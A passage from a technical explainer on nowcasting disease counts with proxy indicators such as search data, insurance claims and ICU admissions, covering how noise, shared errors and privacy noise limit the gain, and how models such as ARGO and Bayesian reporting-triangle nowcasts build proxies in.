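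- The transformed value is artanh(0.33) = 0.34, with a standard error of 1/√48 = 0.144.
- The interval is 0.34 ± 1.96 × 0.144, or 0.06 to 0.63.
- Transforming back gives a partial correlation between 0.06 and 0.56, and a gain between less than 1% and 31%.

A year of data is therefore too little to distinguish a proxy that is barely worth collecting from one that removes nearly a third of the mean squared error. Five years would narrow the range to between 5% and 19% if the relation stayed the same, but it often drifts in that time.

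Even the one-year interval is too narrow if residuals persist from week to week, as they often do. If each week's residuals have a correlation of 0.5 with the previous week's in both series, 52 weeks contain about as much information as 31 independent weeks. The interval for the partial correlation would then include zero. The estimated gain is also biased slightly upward, because a squared correlation cannot be negative. In a year of independent weeks, a useless proxy would show an apparent gain of about 2% on average, and the best of 50 useless proxies would show much more.

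A more direct test is to rerun the nowcast on past dates with and without the proxy, using only the data available on each date, and compare the errors. The comparison includes the error that comes from estimating the coefficients, which the partial correlation leaves out.

### Five indicators for COVID-19

McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) ran this kind of test on a large scale in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* They forecast case rates 7 to 21 days ahead instead of nowcasting them, but they too asked whether a proxy adds anything once past counts are in the model. They argue that correlations cannot settle this, even when the proxy is shifted in time to allow for its lead.

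The target was the seven-day average of daily reported cases per 100,000 people in each of 306 US hospital regions, from June to December 2020. The baseline was an autoregressive model, which predicts a series from its own past. It used the latest case rate and the rates one and two weeks earlier. The researchers refitted it every day to the previous 21 days of data, pooled across all regions for a total of 6,426 observations. Though simple, it was competitive with the leading models whose forecasts the CDC published.

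They then added five indicators, one at a time, each with its latest value and its values one and two weeks earlier:

- **Visits for COVID-like symptoms**, from the insurance claims of one company, Change Healthcare. On average these barely improved the forecasts.
- **Visits with confirmed COVID-19**, from the same claims. These gave one of the two largest improvements at short range.
- **Doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms**, from other insurance claims. These gave the other.
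- **A Facebook survey** asking people whether they knew someone nearby who was ill. This helped most at long range.
- **Google searches for loss of smell or taste.** These gave a moderate improvement.

McDonald and colleagues measured error with the weighted interval score, which penalizes a forecast for wide intervals and for outcomes that fall outside them. The indicators reduced this score by 2.5% to 10% in most regions but made it markedly worse in a few. The researchers call the gains "modest" and doubt that more sophisticated models would change this conclusion.

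The evidence that the gains are real is good but uneven. Replacing each indicator with values from randomly chosen places and dates removed the improvement, so it did not come merely from having more variables in the model. When average scores were compared, only the survey gave a significant improvement at the 5% level. With geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very large errors, four of the five indicators did.

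Most of the improvement came when case rates were flat or falling. An early warning is most valuable during a rise, but when cases were rising by at least 25% a week, only the Google searches improved the forecasts on average, and the indicators from insurance claims often made them worse. One likely reason is that the indicators led cases by less during rises. McDonald and colleagues scored each indicator's lead by its correlations with later case rates over 56 days, and found that the lead tended to be clearer when cases were flat or falling.

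The result for Google searches also needs some caution because the researchers used the final values as if they had been available immediately. Google did not begin to publish these data until September 2020, and throughout the year they came at least a week late. The researchers ignored the delay because they did not consider it inherent in the data, which gave the searches an advantage that the other indicators lacked. But Google withheld the figures for about two thirds of the regions, on average, to protect privacy, and the model treated these missing values as zeros, which probably reduced the benefit of including the searches.

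The researchers also repeated the analysis with final data throughout. At seven days ahead, every model's error was at least 8% larger with data vintages than with final data, a difference about as large as the gains. The ranking of the indicators also changed. The two indicators of visits for COVID-like symptoms performed almost equally well on final data, but the one from Change Healthcare lost nearly all its value on vintages because its recent figures had heavier backfill.

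The benefit was less clear for whole states, where only Google searches improved the forecasts at every range. State counts are larger and less noisy than regional ones, so past counts predict future ones better and leave less for a proxy to explain. This fits what partial correlation predicts, since the indicators were the same kinds of data as in the regional forecasts but the baseline from past counts was better.

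### A perfect nowcast of influenza

Another way to find out how much a proxy could add is to give the model the true value that the proxy is meant to estimate. Osthus, Daughton and Priedhorsky (2019), in *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts*, did this with a forecasting model that otherwise used only CDC's past figures for the share of clinic visits for influenza-like illness. In earlier work, this model had outperformed every entrant in two seasons of CDC's national forecasting challenge, including many that used internet data.

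CDC's figures arrive about a week late, so the latest week is always missing. The researchers compared three versions of the model:

- **No nowcast:** the latest week stayed blank.
- **Search-based nowcast:** they filled the blank with an estimate from Google searches. A regression chose from 573 flu-related queries and kept 17 on average. Its correlation with the final figures averaged 0.885, but ranged from 0.575 to 0.988 across regions and seasons.
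- **Perfect nowcast:** they filled the blank with the final figure, which nobody could have known at the time.

They ran each version for the United States and its ten health regions, over five seasons of 25 weeks each, which makes 1,375 scenarios. Except for the version deliberately given later figures, the models used only the CDC figures available on each date. This mattered because CDC had revised some first figures by up to 25%. Even small revisions could change a target. In one region, the peak of the 2014–15 season moved from late January to late December when the peak figure changed from 5.22% to 5.25%.

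In each scenario the models forecast seven things: the figures for each of the next four weeks of data, and the season's start, peak week and peak height. Skill is the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to outcomes at or close to the true one, so it ranges from almost 0 to 1.

| Version | Average skill |
|---|---|
| No nowcast | 0.368 |
| Search-based nowcast | 0.402 |
| Perfect nowcast | 0.442 |

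The search-based nowcast brought an improvement of 0.034, a little under half of the 0.074 that a perfect nowcast would have brought. These differences are larger than they look, since in CDC's 2016–17 challenge, which had 30 models, first place led seventh by roughly 0.034 and eleventh by roughly 0.074.

The search-based nowcast improved average skill in every region and every season, but it made the short-term forecasts worse in December and early January, when influenza usually rises fastest. Osthus and colleagues infer that the nowcasts were biased in those weeks. A correlation of 0.885 over a whole season mostly reflects the season's rise and fall, so a nowcast can reach it and still have large errors during the steepest part of the rise. The model also treated the nowcast exactly like a CDC figure, with no allowance for its larger error, which may have made the forecasts worse. A model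 that gave the nowcast less weight might have avoided some of the loss. The perfect nowcast improved the short-term forecasts in every week.

The benefit also depended on what the model was forecasting. It was largest for the missing week itself, shrank with each further week, and was small for the start and peak of the season. Knowing this week's figure exactly does little to help predict how high the peak will be in two months' time.

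The skill of 0.442 is the most this model's forecasts can gain from filling in one missing week. A health agency that needed a skill of 0.5 would have to improve the forecasting model in other ways, because better search data would not be enough. This limit does not apply to the accuracy of nowcasts. A perfect nowcast has no error, so for an agency that only wants to know this week's figure, the potential gain is 100%.

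The ceiling may not apply to other models, although Osthus and colleagues expect most to show the same pattern. It could be higher if two weeks were missing instead of one, or if searches contained information about coming weeks that this week's figure lacks. Even in this model, the test understated the value of a perfect nowcast. The model still allowed for backfill, as if the figure were not final, so its forecast for the missing week remained uncertain even though the figure supplied was correct.

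## What does noise in the proxy or in the counts do to the gain?

Random noise in a proxy reduces its gain by the share of the proxy's variance that is noise. If a fifth of the variance is noise, the proxy loses a fifth of its gain. Noise in the counts has a less predictable effect because it can make a proxy look worse or better than it is.

### Noise in the proxy

Suppose the analyst wants the number of flu searches, X, but receives W = X + U, where U is random error unrelated to both searches and cases. The reliability of W, λ, is the share of its variance that is signal:

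λ = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(U))

The noise multiplies the proxy's variance by 1/λ but does not change its covariance with the target. The correlation therefore falls from ρ to ρ√λ, and the gain falls from ρ² to λρ².

If the correlation is 0.9 without noise, noise with a quarter of the proxy's variance gives a reliability of 1/1.25 = 0.8 and cuts the gain from 81% to 65%. Noise with the same variance as the proxy gives a reliability of 0.5 and cuts the gain to 41%. If weekly cases have a standard deviation of 100, the typical error is 44 cases without noise, 59 with the smaller amount of noise and 77 with the larger.

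Statisticians use the term attenuation for this weakening of the correlation. Charles Spearman described it in 1904, but Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020) find in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* that the life sciences have largely neglected it. A longer series does not remove attenuation, because it only makes the estimate of the weakened correlation more precise.

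Noise reduces a proxy's gain more when the baseline already uses past counts. In an earlier example, a proxy had a correlation of 0.90 with both the target and last week's count. Last week's count explains 81% of that proxy's variance, so only the other 19% can improve the nowcast. Adding noise with a quarter of the proxy's variance lowers the reliability of the whole series to 0.8, but it lowers the reliability of that 19% to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.25) = 0.43. The gain falls from 11% to 5%.

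### Why the attenuated slope is right for prediction

Noise in the proxy also flattens the regression line, multiplying its slope by λ, because it raises the proxy's variance but not its covariance with the case counts. In the earlier example of searches averaging 10,000 a week, a correlation of 0.9 without noise gives a slope of 0.045 cases per search. Adding noise with the same variance as the noise-free searches halves the slope to 0.0225.

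The flatter slope is the right one for a nowcast that has only the noisy figures, even though it understates how much cases rise with real searches. Suppose the recorded figure is 12,000, 2,000 above average. With a reliability of 0.5, the best guess is that half of the excess is noise and real searches are 1,000 above average. At 0.045 cases per search, that is 45 extra cases. The flatter slope gives the same answer directly, since 2,000 × 0.0225 = 45. An analyst who changed the slope back to 0.045 would add 90 cases by treating the noise as real searches.

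### When the noise changes

The flatter slope is right only while the noise stays the same. Suppose the analyst learned the slope a from clean data and now applies it to noisy data. The old error remains, and the noise adds a²Var(U) to the mean squared error. Since a = ρσ_Y / σ_X, the gain becomes

ρ²(1 − Var(U) / Var(X)).

When the noise is as variable as the proxy, the gain is zero whatever the correlation was. With more noise, using the proxy makes the nowcast worse. The table shows this for ρ = 0.9.

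| Noise variance relative to the proxy's | Gain after refitting | Gain with old slope | Typical error after refitting | Typical error with old slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 81% | 44 | 44 |
| A quarter | 65% | 61% | 59 | 63 |
| Half | 54% | 41% | 68 | 77 |
| Equal | 41% | 0% | 77 | 100 |
| Double | 27% | −81% | 85 | 135 |

The same calculation works if the original data were already noisy. If the gain was G at fitting, and a change in noise has since multiplied the variance of the recorded proxy by V, the gain is now G(2 − V). The proxy therefore makes the estimates worse once its variance has more than doubled. If the noise disappears, the old slope is too shallow. A proxy fitted at a reliability of 0.5 and then used without noise would have a gain of 61%, compared with 81% after refitting.

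It takes much less noise to cancel the gain over a good baseline. In the example with last week's count, only 19% of the proxy's variance was new information, so extra noise with that much variance would cancel the gain.

In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in simulated medical predictions. Their models used a measurement to estimate the probability of an outcome that occurred in about half of patients. The researchers fitted each model to 2,000 patients and tested it on 2,000 others. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

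When the noise was the same in both groups, the score barely changed, from 0.217 to 0.218. When the second group's measurements were noisier, the score rose from 0.204 to 0.257, which is worse than always predicting 50%, and the predictions became far too extreme. Models fitted to the noisier kind of measurement from the start scored 0.230, so about half of the increase came from using the wrong coefficients. Models with a second predictor whose noise did not change performed better than models in which both predictors' noise changed. This is some reassurance for nowcasts that also use partial reports.

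### Noise in the counts

Suppose the recorded count is the true number of cases plus random error, with reliability λ_Y, and the proxy's reliability is λ_X. If the two errors are independent, the measured correlation is the true one multiplied by √(λ_X λ_Y). Spearman's correction divides the measured correlation by this factor to recover the correlation between the noise-free series.

That corrected figure is usually too optimistic for nowcasting. Suppose the measured correlation is 0.6, the proxy's reliability is 0.8 and the counts' reliability is 0.7. Three different gains follow:

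- **For the recorded count**, the gain is 0.6² = 36%, with no correction needed.
- **For the true number of cases**, it is 0.36 / 0.7 = 51%. The proxy follows the true number better than it follows the noisy record.
- **For the true number, with a noise-free proxy**, it would be 0.36 / (0.8 × 0.7) = 64%. This is what Spearman's full correction gives, but nobody can achieve it without first removing the noise from the proxy.

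Independent noise in the counts does not bias the slope, because it changes neither the covariance nor the proxy's variance. A model fitted to noisy counts is therefore right on average for the true number, although it needs more weeks of data. But the noise makes the improvement look smaller when it is measured against the recorded counts. Suppose a proxy cuts the true mean squared error from 400 to 200, and errors in the counts have a variance of 600. The measured error then falls from 1,000 to 800, so a gain of 50% looks like one of 20%.

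Corrected correlations are also less stable than uncorrected ones, because the correction divides by a number below 1, which magnifies chance errors. Saccenti and colleagues note that the result can exceed 1. The correction matters most when reliability is low, but it is also most uncertain then.

### The limit from small counts

Even a perfectly recorded count contains chance variation. If conditions in a town would produce 10 cases a week on average, the actual number might be 7 one week and 13 the next. Under the usual assumption that cases occur independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The reliability of the count, as a measure of the underlying level, is then

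λ_Y = Var(M) / (Var(M) + average count),

where M is the expected count, which rises and falls with the epidemic. A proxy that follows M perfectly has a correlation of √λ_Y with the actual count. No proxy can do better unless it also contains information about the chance variation.

The values in the table are for an expected count whose standard deviation is half its mean. The last column gives the largest possible gain over a baseline that already explains 90% of the variance in the expected count.

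| Average weekly count | Reliability | Highest possible correlation | Largest possible gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 20% |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 56% |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 91% |

With an average of 10 cases a week, a correlation of 0.8 between a proxy and the counts is close to the maximum, so searching for a proxy with 0.95 would waste time. The maximum is lower if cases come in clusters, as they do when a disease spreads through households, because clustering increases the chance variation in the counts.

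These limits apply to nowcasts of the exact count. A health agency estimating the underlying level of disease can gain more than the last column shows, although the extra gain will not appear when its estimates are compared with the recorded counts. The limits do not apply to a proxy that counts the same people as the target. If ten patients visit a clinic and later become ten reported cases, the number of visits already includes the chance variation in the number of cases.

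### Errors that both series share

When the proxy and the counts share the same noise, the proxy is useful for estimating the recorded count but can be misleading about the true number of cases. For example, if a new testing site opens, more people visit clinics and more of the existing infections are recorded. Both series rise, although no more people are ill.

Saccenti and colleagues give a formula for this case. If both true series have a variance of 1, each also has independent errors with variance u, and the two share an error with variance s, the measured correlation is

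(ρ + s) / (1 + u + s).

The measured correlation is higher than the true correlation ρ when the shared fraction of the error variance, s / (u + s), is greater than ρ. Weak proxies are therefore the most likely to look better than they are. With ρ = 0.3, u = 0.25 and s = 0.5, the measured correlation is 0.46.

An analyst who tested this proxy against recorded cases would find a gain of 21%, which is correct if the target is the recorded count. But if the target is the true number of infections, using the slope fitted to recorded cases makes the mean squared error 9% larger than it would be without the proxy, because that slope is 0.46 and the best slope for infections is 0.17. The best slope would give a gain of only 5%, and the analyst could not find that slope from recorded cases alone.

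Selective testing also distorts recorded cases. In *Statistical Paradoxes in Coronavirus Case-Counts*, Dempsey (2020) considers the 95,879 tests that Indiana carried out between 25 and 29 April 2020. Dempsey assumes that infected people were 1.5 times as likely as others to be tested, and that the tests missed 13% of infections and gave false positives for 2.4% of uninfected people. Under these assumptions, the share of tests that were positive, corrected for the known error rates, estimated the infection rate no more accurately than perfect tests on a random sample of 168 people would have.

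The number of tests barely affects this result because nearly all the error is bias. More testing helps only if it also becomes less selective. If infected people were 1.2 times as likely to get a test, the equivalent random sample would be 1,025. The factor of 1.5 is an assumption, so the figure of 168 is only an illustration.

Selective testing can distort estimated growth rates when the undercount changes over time. In Dempsey's simulated epidemic, the ratio of one day's estimated infection rate to the previous day's was too high before the peak and too low afterwards. Selection and test errors also interact, and together they can enlarge the bias, shrink it or reverse its direction. Spearman's correction cannot fix these errors because they are not independent random noise.

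Random testing can provide an outside check. Indiana tested a random sample of 3,658 people in the same five days. Fewer than a quarter of those it contacted took part, so this sample may have been selective too.

### Shared errors in controlled experiments

In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) measured the effect of shared errors in 262 experiments that randomly assigned customers of a consumer platform to different versions of the service. The target was the effect on profit during the experiment and the following four weeks, and 69 proxies were candidates. These experiments are not nowcasting, but companies choose proxies for them much as nowcasters do, by how closely the measured effects on each proxy have followed those on profit in the past.

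The proxy and the target come from the same customers, so both can err in the same direction if one group happens to contain more active customers. Provenzano removed this shared error by randomly splitting the customers in each experiment in half, using one half to make a decision from the chosen proxy and the other to measure the reward. The average reward was 0.249, compared with an apparent 0.562 when the same customers served both purposes.

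Subtracting an estimate of the shared error from each proxy's measured covariance with the target can make it harder to choose the best proxy. Suppose proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 and a shared error of 1.0, while proxy B has 0.8 and 0.4. The measured covariances are 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the shared errors gives the correct values, 1.0 and 0.8, but narrows the gap to 0.2 while the random error in each estimate stays the same. Telling the two proxies apart as reliably as before would take sixteen times as many experiments.

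In a simulation based on the real experiments, the uncorrected method put 82% of pairs of proxies in the right order, compared with 64% for a method that removed all the shared error. This was partly because the target was very noisy, with a reliability of 0.104, and partly because better proxies tended to have larger shared errors. When Provenzano set the shared errors to zero in the simulation, the uncorrected method fell to 60%, behind all but one of the corrections. In the real experiments, the methods ranked in nearly the order that the simulation predicted, but none differed from the uncorrected method by a statistically significant amount.

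The reward could be inflated in nowcasting too, but the finding about ranking may not carry over, because there is no reason to expect the proxy most affected by test availability to also be the best one. Splitting the data by comparing visits at one set of clinics with cases from another would remove the chance variation from counting the same patients. It would not help much with changes in test availability, which would affect both sets.

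### Sampling noise in Google Trends

Google Trends, a public tool that shows the relative popularity of search terms, uses only a sample of all searches, and the sample changes. In *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, Medeiros and Pires (2021) downloaded figures for the same search term, place and period several times. For "GDP growth", the correlations between pairs of downloads were 0.50 to 0.56 in Brazil and 0.52 to 0.66 in the United States.

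Two downloads have the same signal but separate noise, so the correlation between them estimates the reliability. For Brazil, it averages about 0.54. If a proxy would have a correlation of 0.9 with its target when Google counted every search, noise at this level would reduce the correlation to 0.66 and the gain from 81% to 43%.

Averaging several downloads reduces the noise. Averages of seven had a correlation of 0.92 with each other in Brazil and 0.95 in the United States, which would raise the gain in the example to about 75%. Medeiros and Pires also tested averaging on cases of severe acute respiratory illness in Brazil, using only search data. They fitted the model to February through May 2020 and applied it to the rest of the year. With averages of eight downloads, the root mean squared error was 889 cases a day, compared with 1,058 on average for single downloads, which ranged from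 901 to 1,341. For deaths, the error was 149 with averages and 159 with a typical single download, but the best single download had an error of 144. These were very popular searches, and the noise is worse for rare ones.

Averaging several Google Trends samples takes time, however. According to *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025), Google stores results for 24 hours, so repeating a download on the same day gives the same figures. Collecting seven samples therefore takes about a week, and by then the proxy may have lost most of its lead over the case counts.

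Averaging several downloads of the historical data, for which there is plenty of time, can reduce the gain if the current week's value comes from a single download, because the noise then differs between fitting and use. In the Brazilian example, coefficients learned from averages of seven downloads and applied to a single download would have a gain of about 21%, compared with 43% for coefficients learned from single downloads, even though single downloads are noisier training data.

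Google can also change the data. The 2025 paper cites a report by Myburgh that a new sampling method in January 2022 produced higher search volumes. Such a change can alter both the level and noise of a series, and a model fitted to earlier data would not account for either.

### Noise added to protect privacy

Some data providers add noise on purpose. *Google COVID-19 Search Trends Symptoms Dataset* (Bavadekar, Dai and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google did this to data on searches for about 400 symptoms. The method, differential privacy, limits how much the published figures can reveal about any one person. Adding or removing one person's searches on one day can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. Google set ε to 1.68, which makes that factor about 5.4. A smaller ε means stronger protection and more noise.

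The noise added to each symptom count has a standard deviation of about 25 searches for a country, 11 for a state and 4 for a county. This noise is trivial for a country with a hundred thousand searches a day but not for a small county. Suppose a county averages 20 fever searches a day, with a standard deviation of 5 before the noise is added. The reliability of the daily figure is 25 / (25 + 15) = 0.63.

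Weekly figures are much more reliable because Google adds up the week's searches first and adds noise only once. If searches stay high or low for whole weeks at a time, the weekly standard deviation is 35, and the reliability rises to 0.99. But the analyst has to wait for the week to end.

Google publishes a figure only if it has at least a 50% chance of being within 25% of the original value. For a county, this removes most figures below about eight searches. The noise in a figure just above that limit can still have a standard deviation half as large as the figure itself. The rule also creates gaps where searches are rare, which is probably why McDonald and colleagues had so many missing values.

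Unlike most noise, privacy noise has a known size, so an analyst can calculate the reliability in advance. It is also unrelated to the number of cases. As long as ε stays the same and the counts are not too small, the noise causes only ordinary attenuation, and a model fitted to the published data will have the right slope.

Guan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Epidemic Analyses with Privacy-Preserving Integration of Sensitive Data*, tested how privacy noise affects nowcasts of COVID-19 cases in Bogotá. Their model combined a neural network with equations for the spread of disease. They added the noise to realistic but synthetic card transactions by postal code, which the model used alongside public data on cases, deaths, searches and mobility. The table shows the nowcast errors at each level of privacy protection.

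| Privacy protection | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,505 | 1,343 | 29.5% |
| Weak (ε = 10) | 1,237 | 1,124 | 31.3% |
| Medium (ε = 5) | 1,266 | 1,251 | 33.6% |
| Strong (ε = 1) | 1,655 | 1,278 | 34.5% |

The percentage error rises steadily with the noise, as theory predicts, but the root mean squared error is 18% lower with weak privacy protection than with none. Random noise cannot add information about cases, but it can keep a neural network from overfitting its training data, which may explain the improvement. The differences may also be due to chance. The forecasts for Medellín suggest that chance matters a great deal, because privacy noise raised the root mean squared error from 524 to 776 in one version of the model and lowered it from 568 to 330 in another.

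The Bogotá results also do not show how much the transactions contributed, because the comparison by privacy level does not include the same model without them. It includes only a different kind of neural network, which had a root mean squared error of 2,081 with strong protection. At that level, the scale of the noise for each postal code and week was 627 times the largest transaction the method allowed, because the noise had to hide everything about a merchant who might appear in 627 weekly records. A nowcast that gets only 10% worse when one of its inputs becomes that noisy may not have been gaining much from that input.

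## How is a proxy built into a nowcasting model?

An analyst can add a proxy to a regression alongside past counts, use it to predict the level of disease in a model of the reporting triangle, or treat it as one of several noisy measurements of the same hidden series. A proxy can also help estimate the share of cases that reach the official count, rather than the number of cases. The way the proxy is used determines what data the model needs and how badly it fails when the proxy stops following the target.

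### Past counts and searches in one regression

Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, estimated a weekly CDC figure, the percentage of clinic visits that are for influenza-like illness. Their model, ARGO, takes in CDC's figures for the previous 52 weeks and this week's search volumes for 100 terms. It gives an estimate for the current week, for which CDC's own figure appears one to three weeks later:

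Y_t = μ + α₁Y_{t−1} + … + α₅₂Y_{t−52} + β₁X_{1,t} + … + β₁₀₀X_{100,t} + error

Y is the CDC figure on a log-odds scale. Each X is the logarithm of a search volume, because searches tend to grow exponentially near a peak. The lags cover a full year, so the model can use seasonal patterns as well as last week's level.

The equation follows from two assumptions: this week's flu level depends on past levels plus random noise, and search volumes depend only on this week's flu level plus their own noise. The best estimate is then a weighted average of two estimates, one from past counts and one from searches. Each weight is proportional to the estimate's precision, which is 1 divided by its error variance. Suppose past counts give an estimate of 500 cases with a typical error of 30, and searches give 560 with a typical error of 60. The variances are 900 and 3,600, so past counts get four fifths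 of the weight and the combined estimate is 512. Adding searches reduces the error variance by 20%, which lowers the typical error from 30 to 27. The assumption about searches fails when people search for other reasons, such as alarming news.

Yang and colleagues refitted ARGO's 153 coefficients every week to the previous 104 weeks of data. Ordinary least squares has no unique solution when there are more coefficients than weeks, so they used the lasso, which minimizes the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, κ(Σ|α_j| + Σ|β_i|). The lasso sets a coefficient to exactly zero unless a nonzero value would reduce the squared error by more than it increases the penalty. They chose κ by cross-validation, leaving out parts of the training data and checking the predictions for them. In a trial on data from 2007 to 2009, the lasso's root mean squared error was 36% lower than that of repeating last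 week's figure. A penalty on squared coefficients, which shrinks them but never removes any, gave an error 17% higher.

On average, ARGO kept 14 of the 100 search terms, while two earlier methods that made less use of past counts kept 38 and 45. Many terms that correlate with flu have a partial correlation near zero once the model includes a year of past counts, so the lasso drops them.

The candidate terms came from Google Correlate, a tool that listed the searches most highly correlated with a given series. For CDC data up to March 2009, the list included "march vacation" and "college basketball standings", which are seasonal like flu but otherwise unrelated to it. ARGO often gave such terms a coefficient of zero. When the researchers added data up to May 2010, which included the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, nearly all the new terms concerned illness. The pandemic began outside the usual flu season,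 so it distinguished searches about flu from searches that only followed the same seasonal pattern.

The table shows root mean squared errors from March 2009 to July 2015, as a multiple of the error from repeating last week's figure.

| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| ARGO | 0.61 |
| Three past weeks and Google Flu Trends | 0.91 |
| Three past weeks only | 0.96 |
| Google Flu Trends only | 2.22 |

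ARGO's mean squared error was about 58% lower than that of the model with three past weeks (95% confidence interval 36% to 73%). This overstates what the searches contributed, because ARGO also used 49 more weeks of past figures. A cleaner comparison is between the model with three past weeks and the same model with Google Flu Trends added, which brought a gain of only 9% and made the estimates worse in three of the five regular flu seasons. Google had already merged its search terms into one index, so the regression could scale the index but could not drop the terms that past counts made redundant. Later studies, including *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States leveraging Internet-based data* and *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance*, which covers eight Latin American countries, isolate the contribution of the proxies by comparing ARGO with an autoregression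 on all 52 weeks.

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with the CDC figures that were available each week. ARGO's error rose by about 3%, while the error of the model with three past weeks rose by about 11%. Searches probably helped compensate for the unreliable latest figures. ARGO was also fairly robust to the sampling noise in Google Trends. Across 25 downloads made on different days in April 2015, its root mean squared error for the 2014–15 season averaged 0.226 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.013. The model without searches had an error of 0.332.

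ARGO failed in opposite directions on two occasions. When the H1N1 pandemic began in spring 2009, the coefficients for past counts pulled its estimate of flu down towards the low level normal for that time of year. A week later, refitting had shifted some of the weight from past counts to searches. At the height of the 2012–13 season, searches rose above any level in the training data, and ARGO missed the peak by a week, compared with about four weeks for Google Flu Trends. Refitting can correct such errors only after the official figure arrives, so it cannot prevent the first one.

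ARGO also has no model of reporting delays and treats last week's published figure as complete. This does little harm with influenza-like illness in the United States, but with dengue in Puerto Rico, where few cases are reported in the first week, the most recent lagged counts would be almost meaningless.

Search data are noisier for smaller areas, so two successors to ARGO combine local searches with national ones. *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data* (Ning, Yang and Kou, 2019) reports 30% less error for US regions than the best alternative tested. *Use Internet search data to accurately track state level influenza epidemics* (Yang, Ning and Kou, 2021) reports an average error reduction of 28% for states. These figures compare whole methods, so they don't measure the gain from adding searches to an otherwise identical model.

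### A proxy inside the reporting triangle

When the records contain both the date of each event and the date of its report, a model can combine a proxy with the partial reports. Bergström, Günther and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nowcasting with leading indicators applied to COVID-19 fatalities in Sweden*, used intensive-care admissions to help estimate how many deaths on each day would eventually appear in the official data.

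As in NobBS, the number of deaths that occur on day t and enter the records d days later has the expected value

M_t × p_{t,d},

where M_t is the expected number of deaths on day t and p_{t,d} is the probability of a delay of d days. The actual numbers vary around this value according to a negative binomial distribution, which allows more variation than a Poisson distribution.

The delay part of the model estimates p_{t,d} from past reports. It includes weekday effects, lets the delays change every two weeks, and sets the probability to zero for days when the Swedish agency published nothing, such as Saturday to Monday. The proxy affects only M_t. The researchers compared three versions:

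- No proxy: log M_t = log M_{t−1} + noise
- Proxy level: log M_t = β₀ + βX_t + noise, where X_t is the number of admissions 14 days earlier
- Proxy change: log M_t = log M_{t−1} + βX_t + noise, where X_t is the change in admissions between two consecutive weeks, also with a lag of 14 days

The lag was chosen using data from before the test. It also gave admissions time to be recorded, since only 3.4% took longer than 14 days.

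Suppose the expected number of deaths yesterday was 80, and the rise in admissions two weeks ago implies growth of 5%. Before any of today's deaths are reported, the third version predicts 84. The delay part predicts that a quarter of these, or 21, will be reported on the first day. If 30 are reported instead, the estimate rises by an amount that depends on how variable the early reports are. As more reports come in, they automatically outweigh the proxy.

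The researchers made nowcasts on 117 days between October 2020 and May 2021 and each time scored the estimates for the latest seven days. Their main measure was the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome. For a single-number nowcast, it equals the absolute error. Lower values are better in the first three rows of the table.

| Measure | No proxy | Proxy level | Proxy change |
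|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous ranked probability score | 6.53 | 7.04 | 6.28 |
| Logarithmic score | 3.62 | 3.85 | 3.63 |
| Root mean squared error | 9.18 | 9.95 | 9.09 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 95.9% | 88.5% | 95.0% |

The change in admissions improved the main score by 3.9% and the root mean squared error by 1.0%, which corresponds to a gain of about 2%, but the logarithmic score was very slightly worse. This is weak evidence that the proxy helps, but fairly good evidence about how to use one, because the nowcast became clearly worse when the level of the same admissions replaced the random walk.

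The ranking of the three versions changed during the period these averages cover. Until the end of 2020, the version with the proxy level scored best. Sweden began vaccinating on 27 December, and the relation between admissions and deaths changed. From February to April 2021, this version was much worse than the others, and its estimates were too high for two months.

When the ratio of deaths to admissions shifts, a model that ties the level of deaths to the level of admissions gives wrong estimates until its coefficients reflect the new ratio. The version that uses changes instead of levels starts from the recent level of deaths, so its errors occur mainly while the ratio is shifting. This version underestimated deaths in early January, when admissions were falling faster than deaths, and recovered after about two weeks. It can also fall back to the model without a proxy, because the two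 are identical when β is zero.

Reported infections from 18 days earlier did not improve the nowcasts, with or without admissions. The infection series had far less chance variation, with 951,646 reported infections in the period compared with 4,734 admissions. But it was further from death in the course of the illness, and its relation to deaths depended on who got tested. Bergström, Günther and colleagues later linked the two series in a chain on a public web page, *COVID-19 Nowcasting*, using reported infections to nowcast intensive-care admissions and admissions to nowcast deaths.

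### Estimating how incomplete the reports are

A triangle requires old data vintages. Beesley, Osthus and Del Valle (2022), in *Addressing delayed case reporting in infectious disease forecast modeling*, propose a method for cases where the analyst has final counts from past seasons but no record of how they grew. It begins with a model g, fitted to the past seasons, that predicts the final count from internet data such as searches. The estimate d weeks after the first report is

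Ŷ = w_d g(X) + (1 − w_d) × cases reported so far.

Dividing the number of cases reported so far by Ŷ gives the estimated share of all cases that has been reported. The analyst can then use this share to correct the counts that go into any forecasting model.

The weight w_d falls as reports come in. The researchers used two formulas for it, one of which was 0.5 / (d + 1). If searches predict 100 cases and 40 have arrived at the first report, this formula gives an estimate of 70, which means an estimated 57% of cases have been reported. A week later, with 70 cases in, the proxy's weight is 0.25 and the estimate is 77.5. If the searches are right, both estimates are too low, because the formula averages the prediction with an incomplete count. The other formula, 1 / (d + 1), avoids this at the first report by relying entirely on the proxy. Unlike precision weights, neither weight depends on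 the quality of the proxy.

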